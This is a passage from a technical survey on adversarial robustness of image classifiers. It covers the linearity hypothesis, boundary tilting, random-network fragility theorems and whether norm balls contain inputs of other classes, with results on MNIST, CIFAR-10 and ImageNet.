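Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. Wider networks had higher test accuracy and larger average radii, though the radii eventually plateaued. Fawzi and colleagues had found almost no benefit from extra width, but they had stopped training at an error of about 35%, so their networks were not fitting every label. Both groups estimated the radii with attacks, which give upper bounds.

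Whether extra parameters help also depends on the definition of a successful attack. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) separates attacks that keep the true label from those that may change it. As the number of features grew relative to the number of examples, the standard robust error rose, but the robust error under label-preserving attacks fell. It fell because the models made fewer mistakes on unchanged inputs, even though label-preserving attacks caused more errors among inputs that the models initially classified correctly. The pattern appeared in linear models and in a neural network trained on the same kind of data, with between 1,000 and 16,000 features.

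## Do neural networks fail because they behave almost linearly?

Near-linear behaviour explains why a deliberate change to the input does far more damage than random noise of the same size. Near-linearity alone does not make a classifier fragile, because a linear rule is robust when its weights point in the same direction as the difference between the classes. Networks with random weights are fragile because they are almost linear and their gradients point in arbitrary directions. The evidence on trained networks is mixed, and researchers have not agreed on why they are fragile.

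### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly. Szegedy and colleagues had instead suggested that these examples lie in rare pockets of the input space, which the strong non-linearity of deep networks makes possible. If an attacker changes every coordinate by ε and gives each change the sign of its weight, a linear score increases by ε‖w‖₁, by the dual-norm formula. For n weights of average magnitude m, this increase is εmn, which grows with n even though no coordinate changes by more than ε.

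Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and ε = 0.01. Changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by 0.0001 per input, or 1 in total. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01. The deliberate change moves the score a hundred times as far, although both changes have the same size in every ℓp norm.

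The paper extends this argument to neural networks because engineers build them from components, such as ReLUs, that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. If a network is nearly linear around an input, one gradient should be enough to attack it. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves each coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this step made a maxout network, whose neurons output the largest of several linear functions, misclassify 89.4% of the test images with an average confidence of 97.6%. Along the attack direction, the network's scores followed nearly straight lines and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets of the input space.

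Near-linearity might also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. The paper hypothesizes that trained networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. It tests this by running two simpler models on the maxout network's adversarial examples. When a linear classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they predicted the same class 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, which makes confident predictions only near certain learned points, the figure was 54.3%. Some of this agreement may reflect which digits look alike, since even the RBF network agreed with the maxout network far more often than chance would predict.

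The RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of adversarial examples, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unchanged images. It also generalized poorly. When the researchers trained deeper models with enough quadratic units to resist attack, the models made many errors even on the training set. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to attack.

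### How much more noise a linear rule withstands

Fawzi and colleagues proved how far apart the two kinds of robustness are for a linear rule. Let ρ_adv be its average ℓ2 robust radius. Let ρ_noise be the average size that a change in a random direction can have while altering the answer with probability at most p. For d inputs and any p between 0 and 1/12,

√d / √(2 ln(2/p)) ≤ ρ_noise / ρ_adv ≤ √d / √(1 − 12p).

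With p = 1%, the ratio lies between 0.31√d and 1.07√d.

The factor √d appears because only the part of a change that points along w moves the score. In d dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has a component along w that is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√d. This component exceeds 2.33/√d in 1% of cases, so for large d the ratio should be about √d/2.33. That gives 12 for a digit image with 784 pixels and 24 for a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 colour values.

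Fawzi and colleagues' linear SVM withstood random changes of size 0.97 on digits and 0.94 on photographs, about 12 and 24 times its adversarial radii. For their quadratic and cubic SVMs, the ratios were about 11 on digits and 22 to 24 on photographs, so a curved boundary hardly changed the gap between random and adversarial robustness.

The theorem explains why a classifier can pass a noise test and still fail against an attacker. It doesn't explain why the adversarial radius is small, since the same ratio holds for both robust and fragile linear classifiers.

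### Why high dimension is not enough

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) objects that the score also grows with the number of inputs. In the example with 10,000 inputs, suppose that every coordinate of an input differs by 0.1 from its value on the boundary, always in the direction that favours the correct class. The score is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10, and the attack lowers it by only 1. With 40,000 inputs, the score is 40 and the attack lowers it by 4. In both cases, the attack succeeds only if ε exceeds 0.1.

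Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of pixels by 51. A linear SVM had an error of 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the test images took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases.

They also constructed a task with 10,000 inputs on which a linear rule is robust. The inputs are the pixels of a 100 × 100 image, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. The SVM learned weights near zero for the left half and equal weights for the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the SVM's boundary, and people would also place the resulting image between the two classes.

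These examples show that linearity and high dimension are not sufficient for fragility, but part of the original argument still holds. Enlarging an image copies the difference between the classes into the new pixels. If new inputs instead carry no information about the class, any weight that training leaves on them strengthens the attack without raising the score. A linear rule is therefore fragile when much of its weight lies in directions that do little to separate the classes.

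### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin describe this situation geometrically. Real images occupy only a thin part of the input space. A boundary can separate the classes well there and still pass very close to the data if it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary.

Suppose the first feature is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, while the second is random and rarely differs from 0 by more than 0.001. A linear classifier with weights (1, 0) has a robust radius of 1 at every input. With weights (1, 100), the second feature rarely changes the score by more than 0.1, so ordinary test accuracy is still almost perfect, but the radius falls to about 1/√(1 + 100²) ≈ 0.01.

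Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by the angle between a classifier's weights and the line through the two class means. They varied the regularization of the SVM that separates 3s from 7s. The angle was about 4° with strong regularization and about 83° with weak regularization, and test error was lowest at intermediate regularization. As regularization weakened, the SVM began to fit noise by using low-variance directions, and the changes needed to fool it became smaller and more like random noise.

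The effect is clearer in a version of the black-and-white task where Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no rule could classify new images with an error below 2.5%. With regularization, the SVM's boundary tilted by only 3°. Without it, the SVM fitted every training label, its boundary tilted by 87°, and it became vulnerable to barely visible changes.

This unregularized SVM is a maximum-margin rule, the kind that gradient descent tends towards on separable data in Faghri and colleagues' result. Fitting the meaningless labels makes the minimum radius tiny even though the SVM maximizes it, and the average radius shrinks too. Gradient training can therefore produce a badly tilted boundary even when a much more robust one would classify new images better.

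Preprocessing can have the same effect. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digit data so that every direction had equal variance, a step called whitening. The SVM's test error was then only 1.5%, but changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ could make it misclassify. Rounding errors had left a tiny amount of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening greatly magnified it.

Tanay and Griffin suspect that deep networks suffer from a non-linear form of tilting caused by overfitting, but their experiments cover only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adds the conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. This would explain why the changes needed to fool adversarially trained networks look more like real features of the images.

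### Too linear or not flexible enough?

Fawzi and colleagues present their explanation as an alternative to the linear one. They blame classifiers that are not flexible enough for the task, such as a linear rule that has to tell vertical lines from horizontal ones by their brightness. The two explanations agree about linear classifiers, since *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also says that linear models lack the capacity to resist attack. It adds that a network with a hidden layer can at least represent a function that does.

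The difference concerns neural networks. A large network can represent robust functions, so a lack of flexibility does not explain why it fails. The linear explanation is that training selects a nearly linear function from the flexible family the network can represent. Fawzi and colleagues leave room for this explanation, since they name two possible remedies, more flexible classifiers and better training algorithms.

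Overfitting seems harder to reconcile with a lack of flexibility, because an overfitted model usually has too much freedom. Tanay and Griffin apply the two explanations to different cases, attributing the visible changes that fool a well-regularized linear classifier to its limited expressiveness and the nearly invisible changes to overfitting.

A network can also have enough parameters to fit noisy labels but too few to keep its boundary away from the data, as in von Berg and colleagues' theorem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) reviews related results about the Lipschitz constant, known as the law of robustness. One version covers arbitrary bounded distributions but is much weaker, requiring only that the constant grow like n^(1/d) for n examples in d dimensions. For the CIFAR-10 training images, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so this version barely constrains image classifiers.

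### Networks with random weights

Mathematicians can prove that some non-linear networks are fragile by studying them before training, when their weights are random. A random network has not learned to give correct answers, so the theorems use the prediction-change definition, which does not depend on correctness.

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before it. They proved that, for most such networks and most inputs x, an ℓ2 change of size ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the score. For an image with d = 784 pixels, that size is 1/28 of the image's norm. They showed that the score at x is small and the gradient stays large throughout a ball around x, so moving along the gradient reaches the decision boundary before leaving the ball.

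Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the requirement that layers shrink and showed that these networks are nearly linear on the relevant scale. Their argument has three steps:

1. If a ReLU network has no added constants, multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its score by the same number. It follows that f(x) = ∇f(x)·x.
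2. With random weights, the gradient points in a random direction, so |f(x)| is typically about ‖∇f(x)‖‖x‖/√d. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, is therefore about ‖x‖/√d.
3. Within a ball much larger than this distance, the gradient hardly changes compared with its own length. The linear estimate is therefore reliable, and a small step along the gradient flips the answer.

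For a fixed number of layers, the theorem guarantees that a change of relative size c√(log(1/δ)/d) succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, where c grows exponentially with depth. The networks are fragile here because they are nearly linear and their gradient has no special relation to the input. The black-and-white task does not meet the second condition.

The theorem describes very wide networks. Its proof requires the smallest layer, counting the input, to have at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) log(1/δ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the size of the largest layer and C is a constant. With one hidden layer and a bracketed expression equal to 10, this is more than 10²⁴⁰ units for small δ. Such conditions are often much stricter than necessary, but they mean that the theorem does not directly cover any practical network. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that some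 depth limit is necessary. If the number of layers grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random network can give nearly the same score everywhere and so have no adversarial examples.

### Do trained networks stay nearly linear?

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves near-linearity. Some measurements on trained networks match the scale predicted for random ones, ‖x‖/√d. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, after scaling the images so that ‖x‖/√d = 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found a change with an ℓ2 size of a few units that fooled the network. On ImageNet, Fawzi and colleagues fooled VGG networks with changes of about 0.3% of the image's length, and 1/√d is 0.26% for images with 150,528 colour values. But a similar distance is weak evidence of a shared cause, because a tilted or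 sharply bent boundary could be equally close.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly by finding the linear pieces that a ReLU network crosses on the straight line between an image and its adversarial version. The two images lay on different pieces, and the network was significantly less linear in the fast gradient sign direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that these results falsify the explanation's basic assumption.

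Crossings between linear pieces do refute the strict assumption that both images lie on the same piece. But the network can still be approximately linear between the images, even with many crossings, if the gradient changes little at each one. Bartlett and colleagues proved that wide random ReLU networks are nearly linear, even though they consist of many pieces. The total change in the gradient therefore matters more than the number of crossings.

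The success of multi-step attacks is better evidence against near-linearity. If the loss were linear throughout the ball, the fast gradient sign method would find the worst change in one step, and further steps would not help. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that multi-step attacks work better than single-step ones, which suggests that local non-linearity matters. They also cite work that found adversarial examples among realistic images as well as away from them. A decision boundary that tilts into directions real images never use cannot explain the examples found among realistic images.

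### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues propose instead that networks fail because they assign far too many inputs to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above a threshold, usually 90%. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes the threshold.

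They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances along the samples' principal directions, the participation ratio is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

It equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions and is zero in the rest. The results were approximately:

| Network | Input dimensions | Participation ratio, network's class | Participation ratio, real images |
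|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3,060 | 10 |
| Most robust networks tested, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 250 | 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | 20 |
| CLIP, bedroom and similar scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | 20 |

For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, a caption of random letters gave about the same dimension as a meaningful one. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that each class takes up so much of the input space that every image lies close to every class.

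They illustrate this with a class shaped like a d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The expected squared ℓ2 distance from a random point to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. For a small, low-dimensional ellipsoid with D = 3,072, this is close to 512, the expected squared distance between two random points. As d approaches D, the first term disappears.

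Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had classes that were lower-dimensional and further from random noise. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced only noise-like samples, while one with 71% produced some recognizable horses, dogs and deer. These recognizable samples came from its lowest-dimensional classes, which had participation ratios between 80 and 140.

The correlation is informative, but the two measurements are not independent. Random noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072. If the search reaches the threshold after a tiny change, the resulting samples are still almost the original noise and must also have a high ratio. A short distance from noise therefore helps to produce a high measured dimension. Salvatore and colleagues did check that the distance from real images closely follows the distance from noise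 across networks, at least for the "truck" class.

A classifier can also be robust when one of its classes has a high dimension. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white task, the SVM classifies an image as "white" when the average brightness of its right half is above 0.5. In random noise, that average is typically within about 0.004 of the boundary, so brightening the noise slightly makes the SVM classify it as "white". These brightened noise images vary in nearly all 10,000 dimensions, while real images of the class vary in 5,000. Yet to change the classification of any real image, an attacker must still change the right-hand pixels by 0.5 each.

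Salvatore and colleagues' claim that robustness requires low-dimensional classes is therefore false for classifiers in general, though it may hold for networks trained on photographs. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension of its classes, so lower dimension could be a result of robustness instead of its cause. Training networks to lower the dimension directly and then measuring their robust accuracy would help distinguish the two.

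## Can the ball contain inputs whose correct label is different?

A norm ball can contain inputs whose correct label differs from the label at its centre. On handwritten digits, this happens at radii that researchers have used to certify classifiers. A classifier that satisfies the standard definition of robustness must mislabel every such input. Part of the apparent conflict between robustness and accuracy may therefore come from requiring the centre's label even where the correct label is different.

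### Changes that should alter the answer

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define two kinds of failure. Let h be the classifier, c the oracle label, x an input that h classifies correctly, and x' a changed input within distance ε of x. Then x' is

- a sensitivity adversarial example if h(x') ≠ h(x);
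- an invariance adversarial example if h(x') = h(x), c(x') ≠ c(x) and c(x') is a real class.

The last condition excludes images that belong to no class, such as a smudge that nobody would read as a digit. Without the limit ε, an attacker could replace an 8 with any other digit that the classifier already mistakes for an 8. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) deals with a related case, in which large changes leave the classifier's answer unchanged. Earlier experiments found that such examples carry over from one network to another much less often than ordinary adversarial examples.

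The sensitivity definition assumes that no change of size ε alters the true label. If this assumption holds, the ball contains no invariance examples. Otherwise, a classifier can make both sensitivity and invariance errors, and the error-region definition counts both.

Ignoring some input coordinates can make a classifier both too sensitive and too invariant. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied a classifier that separates points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It uses a point's distance from the centre, calculated without 10 of the coordinates. Lengthening only those 10 coordinates, by about 0.7 in total, moves a typical inner point to the outer sphere, but the classifier still labels it "inner". A change of about 0.45 to a typical outer point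 can shift enough length into the ignored coordinates for the classifier to label it "inner", even though it stays on the outer sphere. Testing only for sensitivity would reveal no problem on the inner sphere, so Jacobsen and colleagues argue for measuring accuracy, sensitivity and invariance together.

### The dilemma of a fixed radius

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. Suppose a distance is not aligned at x. Then some x₂ of another class is at least as close to x as some x₁ of the same class. Whatever radius one chooses around x, there is a problem:

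- If the radius is too small to reach x₂, it doesn't reach x₁ either, so a robust classifier may still misclassify x₁.
- If the radius is large enough to reach x₂, a robust classifier must give x₂ the label of x, which is wrong.

One of their examples starts from an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Pasting a pineapple over the bird is an ℓ2 change of size 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible, but an ℓ2 ball around the photograph that is large enough to contain the noisy image also contains the pineapple image.

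### Redrawing digits inside the ball

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to fairly large changes. Their automated attack searches the training set for an image of another class that resembles a given digit, and may rotate, shift, shear or resize that image to improve the match. It then makes the digit as close to the matched image as the radius allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit.

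Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

| Allowed change | Automated | Hand-made |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A third attack, which could change each pixel by any amount, succeeded in 55% of cases and changed about 26 pixels per successful image. The difference between 37% and 88% shows how much the automated search missed, so its success rate is a poor estimate of how many balls contain another digit.

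The team then tested a network that Zhang, Chen and co-authors had certified in 2019. For 87% of test images, a proof guaranteed that the network would give the correct original label after any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. The network's label matched the one people gave on only 12% of the hand-made images and about 60% of the automated ones (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). The proof is still valid, and the network gave the original label on 96% of the automated images, as certified, but people no longer did.

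Thresholding can make a classifier ignore changes that alter the correct label. If a classifier first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white, changing each pixel of a black-and-white image by up to 0.4 cannot affect its answer. Schmidt and colleagues' thresholds made robust learning easier for the same reason. But thresholding also erases a stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background, which a person can see. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become identical after thresholding.

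Other defended networks also agreed with people less often than an undefended one did. On the successful automated attacks at radius 0.4, the undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, and Binary-ABS, a defended model that thresholds its input, agreed 8% of the time. Measured against the original labels, Binary-ABS had kept 60% accuracy under attack at that radius. Training against larger changes lowered agreement further, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed with people less than the undefended one did. These comparisons use only a few dozen images, so the ordering is more reliable than the exact percentages.

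Tramèr and colleagues explain that a network can ignore real changes of class and still do well on test data by relying on what they call overly robust features. Suppose the true label is the sign of x₁, which is always ½ or −½, while a second feature x₂ is 1 or −1 and matches the label in 99% of the collected data. Using the sign of x₂ to predict the label then gives 99% robust accuracy for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.99. Yet changing x₁ by slightly more than ½ can reverse the true label without affecting the output. Similarly, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in a dataset as tidy as MNIST, though it is not what makes a digit an 8.

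Such a shortcut would work less well if the training data were more varied. Networks trained on rotated and shifted digits agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

### Why no distance matches the labels for free

One might hope to escape the dilemma by finding a better distance. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly aligned one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. The proof has two directions:

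1. Suppose d is aligned with the oracle. Take one correctly labelled example from each class. For a new input x, alignment makes the example from x's own class closer than every other example. A nearest-neighbour rule with one example per class therefore classifies every input correctly.
2. Conversely, suppose a classifier is always right. Define d(x, x') as 0 if it gives both inputs the same answer and 1 if it does not. Members of the same class are then at distance 0 and all others at distance 1, so d is aligned.

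Anyone who had such a distance would have no further need to train a classifier.

But alignment is a very strict requirement. Suppose the inputs are numbers and the true label is the sign. The input 0.1 is closer to −0.1, which has the other label, than to 10, which has the same one, so ordinary distance is misaligned even on this trivial task. A robustness test needs only a set of changes around each input that preserve its label. The lemma doesn't rule out finding such sets, though it does show that no distance can remove the need to know something about the classes.

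### Two Gaussian classes

If we know which change to an input alters its correct label, we can limit that change separately. Shi and Ding (2019) do this in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* for two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. Adding 2μ to every input of the second class gives exactly the distribution of the first, so no classifier could be robust to that change. Shi and Ding call the direction of μ the signal direction.

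Their strong-adversarial example is a changed input x' that gets a different answer from x and satisfies two limits:

‖x' − x‖₂ ≤ ε and |(x' − x)·μ|/‖μ‖₂ ≤ δ.

The first is the usual ball. The second allows only a small movement, δ, along the signal direction.

Take a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the midpoint between the means and whose weights make an angle θ with μ. An input's signed distance to the boundary, counted as positive on the correct side, is normal with mean ‖μ‖₂cos θ and standard deviation σ. An attacker limited only by the ball can reduce it by ε. Under the second limit, when δ is below ε cos θ, the greatest reduction is

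g = δ cos θ + √(ε² − δ²) sin θ.

The first term comes from moving along the signal, and the second comes from moving at right angles to it. The share of inputs that are misclassified or open to attack is then 1 − Φ((‖μ‖₂cos θ − g)/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Setting g = ε gives the share for the ball, and setting g = 0 gives the ordinary error.

Shi and Ding illustrate the setting with 19 × 19 images in which only the central pixel carries the signal. With σ = 1, ‖μ‖₂ = 4, ε = 5.7 and δ = 1.2, the formulas give:

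| Angle θ | Ordinary error | Error under the ball | Error under the strong definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.003% | 95.5% | 0.3% |
| 10° | 0.004% | 96.1% | 3.7% |
| 30° | 0.03% | 98.7% | 64% |

By the usual definition, all three classifiers fail almost completely. This is misleading at 0°, where the attack changes the correct label by turning the central pixel from white to black. The classifier at 30° has a real fault, because an attacker can exploit the 360 irrelevant pixels. Its boundary is tilted in the way Tanay and Griffin described, and only the last column of the table clearly separates the 30° classifier from the best one.

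The radius 5.7 is 30% of the typical length of the noise in such an image, which is √361 = 19. Spread evenly over all pixels, a change of this size is 0.3 per pixel and hard to see. If the radius grows like √d, where d is the number of pixels, a linear rule can be robust in the usual sense only if ‖μ‖₂/σ also grows like √d. Under the strong definition, a constant ratio is enough if θ is small compared with 1/√d.

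Ordinary training does not achieve such a small angle. Shi and Ding came close by training a linear SVM and keeping only its ten largest weights, but this failed when they spread the same signal evenly over all the pixels. The two tasks differ only by a rotation, so the method worked only because it relies on few pixels mattering, which was true in the first task.

This definition also requires knowing the signal direction, which nobody can write down for photographs of dogs and cats. The choice of δ also doesn't exclude every perturbation that changes the correct label. At 0°, the remaining 0.3% consists almost entirely of inputs within 1.2 of the true boundary, where the classifier's answer should change.

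### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unchanged inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured this on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training, and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% with adversarial training at ℓ∞ radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, respectively. With very few training examples, adversarial training sometimes raised accuracy, most clearly on MNIST.

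They also constructed the data behind Göpfert and colleagues' robustness curves, with one strong feature that equals the label y with probability p ≥ ½ and many noisy weak features with mean ηy. For these data, the loss is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's ordinary error is at most e, its robust accuracy for ℓ∞ changes of 2η or more is at most

p·e/(1 − p).

The attack subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature, which gives the weak features the same distribution as in the other class. To derive the bound, let A be the classifier's error rate when the strong and weak features both indicate the true class, and B its error rate when only the weak features do. The ordinary error is pA + (1 − p)B.

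After the attack, the weak features always indicate the wrong class. The strong feature is still right with probability p, and the classifier is then correct only if it follows the strong feature over the weak ones, which happens at rate B. With probability 1 − p, all the features are misleading, and the classifier is correct at rate A. The accuracy under this attack is therefore pB + (1 − p)A. Because p is at least 1 − p, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the ordinary error.

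With p = 95%, the factor is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a standard and robust accuracy of 95%. The bound applies to every classifier, so more data would not help.

Whether this is a fault of the definition depends on what determines the correct label. In the earlier example with η = 0.1 and 900 weak features, a typical attacked input looks exactly like an input of the other class whose strong feature points to the wrong class. Given all its features, the odds are more than three million to one against its original label. If the data distribution determines the correct label, the attack has changed that label, and the most accurate classifier should change its prediction. Tsipras and colleagues have in mind a different case, in which people recognise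 the object by the strong feature and do not notice the weak ones. The original label then remains correct, so accuracy does conflict with robustness.

Suggala and colleagues remove the conflict by counting only changes that keep the true label. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) removes it with a robust error called SCORE, which measures how far a classifier's predictions are from the true label probabilities at each changed input, rather than from the answer for the original. At the typical attacked input above, the classifier should therefore be nearly certain of the other class. The true rule is optimal under both definitions, but neither proposal shows how to learn the labels of inputs that never occur in the data.

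### Classes that lie far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) dispute that real images resemble this construction. They call data r-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data, a rule that gives each input the label of the nearest class is right throughout the ball, with no loss of accuracy. If x belongs to class y and x' is less than r from x, then x' is less than r from class y and, by the triangle inequality, more than 2r − r = r from every other class.

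They then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels:

| Images | Within the training set | From test to training set | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the usual radius. In Tsipras and colleagues' data, by contrast, the Gaussian noise makes the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification.

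Their experiments support the second half of this. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of unchanged training images correctly but only 83.5% of unchanged test images. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 44% on test images. The network had learned a function that was accurate and robust on the training images but did not generalise to new ones. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, helped somewhat. Adding it to TRADES, a training method that penalises changes of answer within the ball, raised accuracy on SVHN from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack and from 91.9% to 94.1% on unchanged images.

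Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not be able to find one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of tasks, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple algorithm learns a linear rule with 100% ordinary accuracy on every task, yet every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%. In these tasks, one feature always reveals the label but is vulnerable to attack, and the robust solution depends on a rule that the learner cannot work out from the data.

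Separation is also less common outside the four image collections. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) tested 13 other datasets. Eight were fully separated, but the other five contained nearly identical examples with different labels. In the worst case, 32% of the examples had to be removed to separate the classes. For most of the 13, the paper shows only that r is at least 0.00001, which may be far too small to matter.

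Even in a well-separated dataset, the ball around an image can contain inputs from another class. The smallest distance between MNIST training images of different classes is 0.737, more than twice 0.3, so the nearest-class rule would be perfectly robust on the training images at radius 0.3. But when Tramèr and colleagues altered digits at that radius, people gave about a quarter of them a different label. This is possible because separation only measures distances between images in the dataset, and the altered images were not in it. Yang and colleagues' result therefore shows that accuracy and robustness are compatible when the original labels are the standard, but not that those labels remain correct throughout the ball.

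### What people see in attacked photographs

The same problem occurs on CIFAR-10 at the standard ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the network behind the 74% figure that Brau and colleagues cite. It classified 93.68% of unchanged test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Three members of the team then labelled the 2,629 attacked images the network misclassified.

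On average they labelled about 64% of these correctly. If people would label all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%. With the help of GPT-4's answers, the team judged 727 images invalid because too few of the four labellers could recognise the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect turned the image into a picture of another object. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and people's estimated accuracy to 96.46%.

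The human figure is rough. It comes from three people who knew the project, and they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same images before any attack, which accounts for about three of the nearly ten points they lost. AutoAttack searched for changes that would fool the network, not the people, so the figure doesn't measure human robustness.

The human estimate is close to the 90% ceiling in Bartoldson and colleagues' fitted trend. The paper concludes that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible, which is too strong a claim for classifiers in general. The nearest-class rule would score 100% on separated images, because the benchmark counts the original label as correct whether or not it still fits. The ceiling applies to networks that learn in roughly the same way as those used to fit the trend. A network that scored well above 90% might be more robust than people, or it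 might be ignoring changes that alter the correct label, as the certified MNIST network did.

The best networks are still far from that point. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at radius 8/255 has 75.28% accuracy under attack, only about 1.5 percentage points above Bartoldson and colleagues' network. Its accuracy on unchanged images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

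Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture, where published figures existed. The last column gives the average loss of accuracy on unchanged images in those exact matches, and the other two columns cover all models:

| Images and radius | Accuracy, unchanged images | Accuracy under attack | Loss against same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
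| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The loss is common and often large. But these comparisons cannot show how much of it is unavoidable, because the published models also differ in their training data and settings. Invalid images may contribute to the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues found early evidence that the attacks used during adversarial training also produce such images, in which case the network learns some wrong labels.

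## Which norm and radius should be used, or should something replace the ball?

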